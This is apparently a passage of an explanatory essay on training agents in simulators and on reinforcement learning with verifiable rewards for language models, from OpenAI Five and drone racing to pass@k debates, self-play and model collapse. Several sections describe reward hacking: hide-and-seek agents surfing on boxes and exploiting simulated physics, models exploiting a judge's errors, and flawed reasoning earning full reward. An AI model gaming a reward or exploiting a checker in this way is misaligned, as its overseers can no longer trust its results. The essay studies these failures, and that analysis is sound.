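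Shaped rewards can also lead training to miss an improvement. While fixing a bug, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unchanged version. Berner and colleagues believe training had missed this change because it produced more wins but hardly any more shaped reward.

### Surfing on boxes

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a hide-and-seek game with a much simpler reward. Hiders got 1 point at each step if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and seekers got the opposite. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, but they got no reward for using the boxes and ramps.

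After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to push ramps against the walls and climb in. Ten million games later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them before they built anything.

After 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box, and ride the box to the shelter. The researchers had not expected any further strategies to emerge. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground, and any box they were gripping moved with them, so a seeker could move a box while standing on it. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes first.

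The training procedure treats climbing a ramp and surfing on a box the same way, because both lead to more reward. Only someone who knows how real boxes behave can tell that box surfing is useless outside the simulator. Baker and colleagues also saw hiders escape from the play area behind a shield of boxes and agents exploit inaccuracies in the simulated physics.

More training can make this worse, because a search for high-reward strategies also finds ones the simulator overrates. Suppose 100 strategies are equally good, but the simulator misjudges each one by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the strategy that looks best will seem about 2.5 points better than it is. With 10,000 strategies, the average overestimate rises to about 3.9 points.

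### Averaging over many simulators

Designers often know that a simulator is wrong without knowing by how much. If nobody knows the friction between a robot's fingers and a cup, they can train the robot on many different values. This is called domain randomisation, and its objective is to maximize

J(π) = E_{ξ∼p}[V(π, ξ)],

where ξ is one setting of the simulator, p is the distribution from which the designers draw the settings, and V(π, ξ) is the average total reward of policy π in that setting.

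Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used this method to train a network to locate objects in pictures, covering the simulated objects in random, unrealistic textures. The network could locate real objects to within 1.5 centimetres, although it had never trained on a real photograph. They suggest that with enough variety in training, the real world may be, for the network, "just another variation".

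A robot trained in simulation may fail in the real world if the true value of a physical property lies outside the range that the designers chose. Suppose a robot lifts a cup weighing 3 newtons by squeezing it from both sides with force F. If the friction coefficient is μ, friction can hold up a weight of 2μF, so the robot needs F ≥ 1.5/μ. If the designers vary μ between 0.4 and 0.8, a grip of 4 newtons never fails in training. But a wet cup with μ = 0.2 needs 7.5 newtons, so a robot that grips with 4 newtons drops it. The training score doesn't reflect this failure, because it is an average over only the cups in the designers' range.

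A wider range of random settings isn't always enough. If 5% of the simulated cups are wet, and any grip firm enough for a wet cup crushes a dry one, the best fixed grip drops every wet cup and still succeeds 95% of the time. A policy with memory could do better by tightening its grip when it feels the cup slip. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), many researchers use networks with memory. Engineers also usually measure the real system first so that the random settings cover it.

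Designers also have to decide what the agent should ignore. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) divides a scene's properties into relevant ones, such as an object's position, and irrelevant ones, such as its texture. Varying the irrelevant properties during training while the correct answer stays the same encourages the network to ignore them. This works well if the designers have chosen the right properties to vary, but a fruit-picking robot trained to ignore colour would have trouble telling which tomatoes were ripe.

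### Fifty seconds of flight

Designers can measure the simulator's errors instead of guessing a range. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) did this in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* for Swift, a drone that races through square gates using only its onboard camera, motion sensors and computer. They first trained its policy in simulation, which took 50 minutes on a single workstation.

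They then flew the drone around the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in total, while an external camera system recorded its true position. From these flights they built two models of how the simulator differed from reality. One described the errors in the drone's estimates of its own position, speed and orientation, and the other the difference between its simulated and real acceleration. They added both models to the simulator and trained the policy further.

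Swift raced against three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track:

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

It also set the fastest race time, half a second ahead of the best human time. Some of its advantage came from faster reactions. On average, it took off 120 milliseconds earlier than the pilots. But it also flew tighter turns, perhaps because it planned further ahead.

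To find out what the flight data had added, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with other methods in simulation. With perfect sensors and simple physics, every method completed the track. When they added realistic sensor errors or more accurate aerodynamics, Swift could still finish a lap, but a policy trained with domain randomisation and two other methods could not. Swift had an advantage because it had trained on the same model that produced the sensor errors. The other methods did better when they were also given that model, but only Swift finished reliably.

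Swift relied on more real data than the figure of 50 seconds suggests. The simulator's aerodynamics, battery and motor controller were already based on measurements from real flights, and the aerodynamics were fitted to data from the same track.

Swift's weaknesses also reflect its training. Its reward covered progress towards the next gate, keeping the gate in view, smooth control and not crashing. The reward had no term for an opponent, and Swift had no information about where its opponent was. It flew as fast as it could even with a comfortable lead, when a human pilot might slow down to be safe. Of its ten losses, four came from colliding with the other drone and four from hitting a gate. Swift also hadn't learned to recover from a crash, which human pilots can often do.

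### Simulators learned from recordings

Swift's two correction models are small examples of a learned simulator. A world model is a fuller example, in which a neural network learns from recordings to predict what will happen next. An agent can then practise inside those predictions. The designers still have to choose what to record, although they no longer have to write down the physics.

Such a model is most reliable in situations like those in its recordings. Data from a fleet of careful drivers will contain many gentle stops and almost no skids on ice. When an agent brakes hard on a frozen bend, the model may well predict an ordinary stop. An agent looking for the fastest route could then learn to brake late on ice, much as the seekers learned to surf. This bias comes from a skewed sample, and a larger network won't fix it if the recordings stay the same.

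MuZero avoided much of this problem because it kept playing the real game while learning to predict it. If it wrongly predicted that a move would win, it could discover the error by playing the move and losing. A robot can do the same only if someone is willing to let it make the mistake. Swift's corrections also held only for conditions like those in the recordings. Its vision system relied on the track looking the same as in training, so it could fail if the lighting changed. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest collecting data in more varied conditions.

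### Physics problems from a simulator

A simulator can also teach something more general than how to act inside it. Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, used one to write physics exercises for language models. Their program assembles random scenes from pulleys, springs, sliding blocks and other parts, simulates them, and turns the results into questions such as how fast a block is moving after three seconds. A model gets a reward if its answer is within 5% of the simulator's.

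They tested the models on 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad. None of the additional training used physics problems written by people.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 5.7% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 16.1% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 19.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 35.6% | 40.0% |

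Models of every size improved modestly, solving three to six more problems out of 77. Another model, trained on more than 5,000 real physics problems, scored 38.6%, about one problem fewer than the best model here. On JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian entrance exam, the 32-billion-parameter model improved from 34.4% to 52.3%. Prabhudesai and colleagues point out that many of those questions closely match what their simulator covers.

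The gains also extended to problems that the program couldn't assemble from its existing parts. On a question about a rocket leaving a planet near a star, the 32-billion-parameter model failed all eight attempts before simulator training and succeeded in four of eight afterwards. This is only one problem, but the result is consistent with the model having become better at setting up equations in general. All these models had already been trained on a lot of human writing about physics, so the simulator may have improved their use of that knowledge more than it taught them new laws.

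A model could answer some questions correctly even if it treated a block and the wedge beneath it as one solid object. To find such questions, the researchers removed an object or glued a joint in each scene and simulated it again. If the answer stayed the same, they threw the question out. This removed only about 15% of the questions, but the smallest model scored 13.2% with the filter and 7.1% without it.

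The 5% tolerance is a design assumption too. It allows for the simulator's numerical errors, but some answers based on incorrect physics also fall within it. For small angles, students often replace the sine of an angle with the angle itself in radians. At 30 degrees this gives 0.524 instead of 0.5, an error of 4.7%. If the answer is proportional to the sine, a model that makes this mistake still gets full marks.

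### An economy of assumed preferences

Assumptions about what people want are harder to check than assumptions about physics, which a simulator's designers can test against real pulleys. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulates a small economy of four or ten workers who gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. The workers are neural networks, and so is the planner that sets their income tax. The workers learn to do well under the tax, while the planner learns to set taxes that make society better off.

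Each worker tries to maximize

u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L,

where C is the worker's money and L is the total effort spent on work. The constant η determines how quickly extra money loses its value, and the researchers set it to 0.23. With this value, an extra coin is worth about a third as much to somebody with 1,000 coins as to somebody with 10. If η were 0.5, it would be worth only a tenth as much.

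The planner also faces very different workers depending on how much effort building is assumed to take. Building a house takes 2.1 units of effort and pays between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the worker's skill. If we ignore taxes and the cost of materials, the formula implies that the least skilled worker should keep building until they have about 880 coins. If a house took twice as much effort, they should stop at about 40.

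The researchers roughly calibrated skills and effort so that incomes resembled those in the United States in 2018. But workers with different preferences could produce similar incomes and still respond differently to a tax. An earlier paper of the same name, *The AI Economist* (2020), says the system needs no knowledge of the workers' utility functions. This is true of the planner, which sees only things like incomes and trades. But the workers learned their behaviour from a formula that people wrote, and the planner learned from that behaviour.

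In a simple economy where economists already know the best tax, the planner found nearly the same one. In the more complicated economy, its taxes did better than those set by the economist Emmanuel Saez's standard formula. With four workers, they raised a weighted average of the workers' utility by 8% and the product of equality and productivity by 12%. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

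The planner found effects that the formula misses. The formula depends on how strongly incomes respond to taxes. A typical statistical estimate from the simulated data put this response at about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3, partly because a tax on the best builder also affects everyone who sells materials to that builder. A simulation can reveal such effects even if its numbers are wrong for any real country.

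The recommended taxes depended heavily on the details of the simulation, though. In one map, water separated the workers from each other. When the two most skilled workers lived on the side with more resources, the planner taxed fairly high incomes at lower rates than low ones. When they lived on the other side, it did the reverse. Which tax came out ahead also depended on the definition of a better society. Saez's formula always beat a version of the US federal tax on average utility, but often lost to it on equality multiplied by productivity.

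The workers found a way to avoid tax by moving income from one year to another. They couldn't hide income or move abroad, because the simulator had no such actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly argues that the ranking of the taxes depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on people not responding in ways the simulation leaves out. Zheng and colleagues say their results aren't ready for real-world policy, and the follow-up *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021) doesn't endorse using its learned policies either.

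### Language models in place of people

A designer can prompt a language model to play a customer, a patient or a person answering a survey, instead of writing a formula for how people behave. The model was trained on a great deal of human writing, so its answers will often sound like a person's, but they may not match how a particular group of people behaves.

Suppose 60% of a town supports a new bus lane. A model that always gives its most likely answer will say yes every time. The voting effect that lets a chess model outplay the players it learned from makes a model bad at measuring public opinion. Drawing answers at random in the right proportions fixes the total, but it doesn't ensure that the model captures differences between groups. If 80% of older residents and 40% of younger ones support the bus lane, and the two groups are the same size, a model that ignores age can get the 60%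 right and still miss the disagreement between them.

Differences between simulated and real people affect any agent that practises on simulated ones. A real patient may forget a symptom or be too embarrassed to mention it. If a simulated patient lists every symptom when asked, a medical assistant that trains with it gets no practice at drawing the information out. The assistant could score very well in training and still do badly in a clinic.

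Simulated people can also make an agent look worse than it is, as happened with agents trained by self-play in *Overcooked*. But the model simulating those people had learned from recordings of the same game in the same kitchens. A general language model playing a customer may have no such recordings to learn from.

### The big world argument

Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed, his former student and the cofounder of his company Oak Lab, raised a more general objection to synthetic data on a Sequoia Capital podcast. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's model of the world will therefore always be approximate, and the agent has to keep learning.

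The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data is 'a big mistake'* quotes Sutton as saying that any simulation of the physical world is "microscopic" in comparison, and that "there's no way we can have synthetic data for other people's minds". The second claim seems right about contingent information, such as what a particular customer wants.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* treats the agent as part of its environment. The agent is then limited however large it becomes, because a bigger computer running it also makes the world bigger. This version of the argument doesn't depend on how big today's computers are.

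*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a rival view, the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that larger networks represent reality in increasingly similar ways because fewer and fewer simple explanations fit all the data. If so, the simulated worlds these networks generate might come to match the real one, and agents trained in them would work in reality without further adjustment. But networks trained on the same recordings could also all make the same wrong prediction about a skid on ice.

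A more modest reply to Sutton and Javed is that a simulator can be useful without containing the whole world, as long as it gets right what matters for the skill being trained. A model trained on the physics exercises got better at a problem about a rocket taking off from a planet near a star, though none of the exercises showed this situation. Swift's simulator contained only one track, but a drone trained in it beat world champions on that track. Even people who accept the big world picture want simulators for research. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) call for better ones, in which a small agent faces a world too large for it to remember.

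The reply works best when the task stays the same. A second round of real flights and retraining made almost no difference to Swift, presumably because the track hadn't changed and there was little left to correct. But Dota 2's publisher released new versions of the game during the ten months OpenAI Five was training, and the team changed the network and its inputs more than twenty times without starting again. They moved to a new version eight days before the match against Team OG, which they say would have been impossible if they'd had to train from scratch.

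## Can language models go past their training text by practising on checked problems?

OpenAI Five and Swift began as networks with random settings, but a language model is trained on a vast amount of human text before it starts to practise. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) then gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, and trains it to repeat what worked. People supply the problems and the checking program, but they don't have to write out solutions. The model might learn to solve problems that none of the people who wrote its training text could solve, or it might only become more reliable at what it could already do.

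### How RLVR works

An influential early example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers started with a base model and skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. Training then repeated four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, each with its reasoning and a final result.
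2. A program rewards each answer. A mathematical result has to match the known one, and computer code has to pass a set of tests. Answers also earn a reward for keeping to a required format.
3. The training procedure compares each answer's reward with those of the whole group.
4. It adjusts the network to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison uses the formula

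A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r_i is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Leaving the format reward aside, if 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, it gets 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one.

Training then maximizes

J = E[(1/G) Σ_i min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i)] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref).

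G is the number of answers in the group, and ρ_i is the new probability of answer i divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function removes the incentive to push ρ_i much more than ε away from 1, which limits how much one batch can change the model. The last term is the kind of penalty that kept the Diplomacy program Diplodocus close to human play, but here π_ref is a recent copy of the model itself. The researchers replaced that copy every 400 steps, so the model could drift far from where it started.

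Training took 10,400 steps with 32 questions each. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, the model's score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Choosing the most common answer from 16 attempts raised the score to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew much longer, and it went back to check its own steps more often, although training did not directly reward checking.

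People still supplied the base model's text, the questions, the correct results and the required format. The researchers did not use another model to judge mathematics and code, because a model tends to exploit a judge's errors during long training, much as the hide-and-seek agents exploited their simulator. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the scores.

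### One attempt or 256

A rise from 15.6% to 77.9% doesn't show that the model can solve new kinds of problem. It may have had a small chance of solving many of them before. To separate these possibilities, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a pass@256 of 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. To estimate pass@k from n recorded attempts, of which c are correct, researchers compute

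1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that include at least one correct answer. They then average over the problems in a test.

Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of the ten problems on a test. After training, it solves eight of them 90% of the time and never solves the other two.

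| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 15% | 92% |
| After training | 72% | 80% | 80% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model solves more problems if its user can run hundreds of attempts and has a verifier to pick out a correct one.

### The case that RLVR stays within the base model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RLVR models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training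 problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

The base model had also solved nearly every AIME problem that the trained model solved. For two problems, Yue and colleagues measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and it seemed already likely to produce solutions like them. They concluded that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but doesn't extend the range of problems it can solve. Distillation did extend that range. A student trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions did better than its own base model at every number of attempts, presumably because R1 could use methods that the base model couldn't.

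The formula for A_i helps to explain why RLVR has trouble with the hardest problems. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every A_i is zero and the question teaches the model nothing. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, calculate the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers as

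1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

If a model generates 16 answers to a problem, the chance that at least one is correct is about 15% for a problem it solves once in 100 attempts, and 1.6% for one it solves once in 1,000. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on each question only once or twice, so it probably learned nothing directly from most problems this hard. It could still have got better at them by practising easier, related ones.

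Training can also make rare solutions disappear. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) groups problems by how often the base model solves them, and links lost coverage to those it solves only occasionally. If one method works on most problems and another is needed for a few, training that strengthens the common method can push out the rare one. Yue and colleagues raised the number of answers per question during training from 8 to 32, which should make this less likely, but coverage improved only slightly and the base model still overtook the trained one.

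### Lucky answers

Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would solve about 23% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, and 64% in 1,024. Pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, can therefore overstate the ability of a model that guesses.

To check whether the base model had reached its correct answers by luck, Yue and colleagues read its solutions to some of the hardest problems it had solved. In a set of school-level word problems, 24 of 25 had at least one solution with correct reasoning, as did five of six AIME problems, not counting one unclear case. These samples are small, but the programming results support the finding, since code seldom passes a full set of tests by luck.

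Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, had another language model check the reasoning in every solution, and counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its result were right. On the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, a model trained with RLVR stayed clearly ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems are the better test because they appeared after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier sets, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. The checking model also makes mistakes, so Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution and compared strict and lenient ways of combining its verdicts.

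They also explain how a reward for the final result can improve the reasoning behind it. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right result, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. If a share p_c of the answers is soundly reasoned, the average A_i of those answers is

(1 − p_c)(α − β)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α is greater than β, so training favours sound reasoning on average. But a faulty method that reliably gives the right result earns the same reward as a sound one. Even late in training, many of the correct answers to easy questions still contained flawed reasoning.

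So luck explains at least some of the base models' strength on the AIME, and Yue and colleagues' conclusion looks too strong for that test. Luck explains their programming results much less well.

### Longer training and outside help

NVIDIA researchers used ProRL, a 2025 method, to train a small model for much longer than usual and on more kinds of task. They reported that the prolonged training widened the set of problems the model could solve, and argued that earlier experiments had used too narrow a range of tasks and stopped too soon.

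Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, retested ProRL's models with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 problems that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Of the 48, 39 were outside mathematics, in areas such as logic puzzles, science and programming.

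Training can greatly raise a model's success rate without enabling it to solve new problems. On a graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL solved 96% of the instances in one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved every instance when given 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL still solved more than the starting model at the largest number of attempts shown.

Some of the losses may be lucky guesses that the trained model no longer makes. With 8,192 attempts, the starting model solved 93.3% of the 2024 AIME problems and ProRL's first version solved 83.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30. A program guessing at random would solve nearly all of them with that many attempts, so this comparison provides almost no evidence about reasoning.

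Cai and colleagues first gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those it rarely or never solved. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and the student learned to imitate them before going through ordinary RLVR. They repeated this three times for each of five models.

| | ProRL, second version | Cai and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One model, already distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters |
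| Solutions from a teacher during training | None | 20 to 43 per round |
| Attempts allowed in the test | 1,024 to 16,384 | 256 |
| Problems gained | 48 | 226 |
| Problems lost | 175 | 38 |

The figures for Cai and colleagues' method are totals across the five models, so the same problem can count more than once. On average, their method raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while RLVR without the teacher lowered it by half a point. A few dozen solutions from the teacher may be enough to give the model its first successes on a hard type of problem, which RLVR can then build on. But Cai and colleagues didn't report results for a model given the teacher's solutions without RLVR, so it isn't clear how much RLVR added.

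Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt and only 16.7% in 256 attempts, yet Wen and colleagues considered the same model good enough to judge other models' solutions to those problems. Perhaps the test cut its answers short or didn't recognise their format. If so, part of the improvement could come from learning to finish answers within the length limit or format them correctly.

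Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer a way to reconcile the conflicting results. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with the most common digit appearing about 16 times as often as the rarest, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Practice on the common digits reduced the network's coverage, while practice on the rare ones widened it until the network began to forget the common ones. A network that started from random settings didn't lose coverage.

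They found a similar trade-off in language models. In mathematics, where a model has already learned a lot, forgetting can hide what it gains on hard problems. It has little to forget on an unfamiliar puzzle, so its coverage can grow. This fits ProRL's gains outside mathematics quite well, though the same model also stopped solving 113 problems there.

NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of training steps and that the model sometimes got worse. The paper proposes sampling more answers to each question. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, sampling 512 answers instead of 16 raises the chance of at least one success from 15% to over 99%.

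### Solutions too unlikely to find

Saying that a solution is "already in the base model" can be misleading. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives every possible text some probability above zero, so in the strictest sense no training can add a new answer. The important question is whether the base model would ever produce the solution in practice.

Suppose a proof is 1,000 tokens long and the base model gives each correct next token a probability of 90%. The model will write the whole proof with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, less than one in 10⁴⁵. If training raises the probability of each token to 99.9%, the model will write the proof 37% of the time. Training has only shifted probability between texts the model could already write, but nobody would have found that proof by sampling from the base model.

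There are usually many ways to write a correct proof, so the real odds are better than this. But the same argument applies to AlphaZero, whose untrained network could in principle have played a perfect game by chance. Yue and colleagues' results show that RLVR added little on problems that a base model can solve in a few hundred attempts. They don't show what RLVR can do on problems that need a long chain of correct steps.

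### Models that set their own problems

RLVR still needs problems, and people have written most of them. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 system, a single model writes small programming tasks and then solves them. For example, it might write a program that doubles every number in a list and reverses the order. It may then have to work out the program's output for a given list, find a list that produces a given output, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. Running the code shows whether the answer is right.

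R-Zero, also from 2025, trains two copies of a model, one to set problems and one to solve them. The setter gets a higher reward for problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the solver. R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct, so it can reinforce a mistake that the solver usually makes.

Absolute Zero and R-Zero both improved quickly at first. But Liu and colleagues, who studied how such loops can keep producing something to learn, report that Absolute Zero tended to set trivial tasks, such as a program that returns its input. R-Zero's performance peaked early and then declined. When Liu and colleagues ran a similar loop, the epiplexity of its tasks fluctuated instead of growing, and the solver got worse.

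*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a related method in which models train on their own answers to mathematics problems. The score of a model with 7 billion parameters rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, and that of a model with 1.5 billion rose from 37.1 to 40.3. Further rounds added little or did harm, probably because errors in the models' answers accumulated.

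Liu and colleagues propose three remedies:

- When the solver improves, use it to improve the setter and the verifier too, so that they don't fall behind.
- Give the model more parameters or more time to reason as the tasks become richer.
- Let the system look for outside material, such as documents about things it keeps getting wrong.

Their own experiments were small and mainly diagnosed the problem, so they don't show that the three remedies together would keep a loop improving. For theorem proving, Bailey and colleagues' *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) adds a frozen "Guide" that scores proposed problems to keep them from degenerating.

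A larger test of outside material comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, a different group. In SPADE, one model writes complete games or simulated office tools as computer programs, including the rules and the scoring, and then learns to use them. It also writes a hint for each one. Much of the designer's reward is

r_D = (average score with the hint) − (average score without it).

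If the model scores 0.8 with the hint and 0.3 without it, the designer earns 0.5. The designer earns nothing for a game that is impossible or that the model has already mastered, because the hint doesn't raise the score. The researchers combined this reward with another for games that the model wins about half the time.

A model with 30 billion parameters raised its average score on eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and puzzles from 50.2 to 58.3 after training on its own games. The same model reached only 53.0 after training on a fixed set of environments built by people. Most of the gain from the games was on puzzles that resemble them, and the score on the 2025 AIME rose by only 1.3 points.

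SPADE also depended on human text for the variety of its games. In every round, the designer read passages from a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science documents. On a measure where 1 means every game is different, the games scored 0.68 with the documents and 0.04 without them.

Yu and colleagues found something similar when they asked four language models for 1,000 tasks each. Without examples, the most varied set amounted to only about 12 distinct kinds of task. When the models started from 175 human-written tasks, the best method produced about 29 kinds, but the new tasks were also more like the human ones. A model that sets its own problems can therefore practise without human solutions, but its problems can still reflect people's idea of what a problem looks like.

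### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from human proofs and then generated many more of its own, has a much stricter verifier than most RLVR systems. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step, so guessing the right final answer doesn't count. To give it enough to practise on, DeepMind used a language model to translate mathematics problems from natural language into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for proofs or disproofs and learned from those that passed the check, much as AlphaZero learned from its search.

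At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours in total. For the hard problems, AlphaProof generated many variations of the question and trained on them until it could prove the original. An easier variation can supply the first success when all 16 answers in a group are wrong.

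The Olympiad problems were new to AlphaProof, but their authors already knew the solutions. A stronger test is a problem that nobody has solved.

### Proofs that nobody had written

By late 2026, AI systems had passed that test several times. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The proof checker Lean verified the proof. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), Sophie Huiberts, who works on optimization, calls the conjecture one of the two big open problems in her field.

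The same month, a system running an Anthropic model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day of its run. The conjecture limits how much faster quantum computers can be at certain yes-or-no questions. Scott Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). They also said OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

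These results go beyond human data in the second sense, because the systems produced knowledge that no human text contained. They don't do so in the third sense, because the models had learned from human mathematics, people had posed the questions, and the Yang–Mills proof built directly on human work. A finished proof also doesn't show how much of the ability came from RLVR and how much from pretraining, search or the people running the system.

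### Thirty rounds of a board game

The practice described so far changes a model's parameters. People also learn on the job, and a model that could do this after training would need much less preparation for each new task. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), language models played the opening part of *Earthborne Rangers*, a little-known card-based game, up to 30 times in a row. The models had the rulebook and could take notes, and only the last fifth of their games counted towards the final score.

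GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear improvement from the first game to the last and stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21. They tried few of the possible decks, although they had plenty of games to experiment. They also wasted cards, which serve as the player's health and remaining time. The expert lost about 0.6 cards per round to the game's main form of damage, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1, and random play lost 3.5.

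A written strategy guide added 2 to 3.5 points, and a more detailed one that Epoch AI tried later helped more. So part of the difficulty was working out the right lessons, not just applying them. The expert's score is based on one experienced player's recollection. The results are from July 2026 and cover only models available by then.

The models' parameters stayed the same throughout the test, so it doesn't contradict the gains from RLVR. Epoch AI thinks that focused training could plausibly improve play, and the game has a score that a program can compute. But somebody would first have to turn the game into a training environment, as people did for the mathematics problems.

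## What happens when models train on model output again and again?

R-Zero, which sets and answers its own problems, improved for a few rounds and then got worse. Researchers have more thoroughly studied a simpler loop, in which each new model learns to imitate the previous model's unchecked output. They call the resulting loss of quality or variety "model collapse".

### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

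Suppose heights in a town follow a bell curve with an average of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. A statistician measures 100 people, fits a bell curve to the results and throws the measurements away. A second statistician draws 100 imaginary people from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to them and passes the new curve to a third.

The usual maximum-likelihood method estimates the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, as

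σ̂² = (1/n) Σ (x_i − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average of the n sampled heights. This is slightly too small on average, because a sample lies closer to its own average than to the true one. The expected estimate is (1 − 1/n)σ², so with 100 samples the expected variance shrinks by 1% per generation. After 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the original. A curve with that variance has a standard deviation of about 6 cm. If its average is still 170 cm, people over 190 cm have gone from one in 44 to about one in 2,000.

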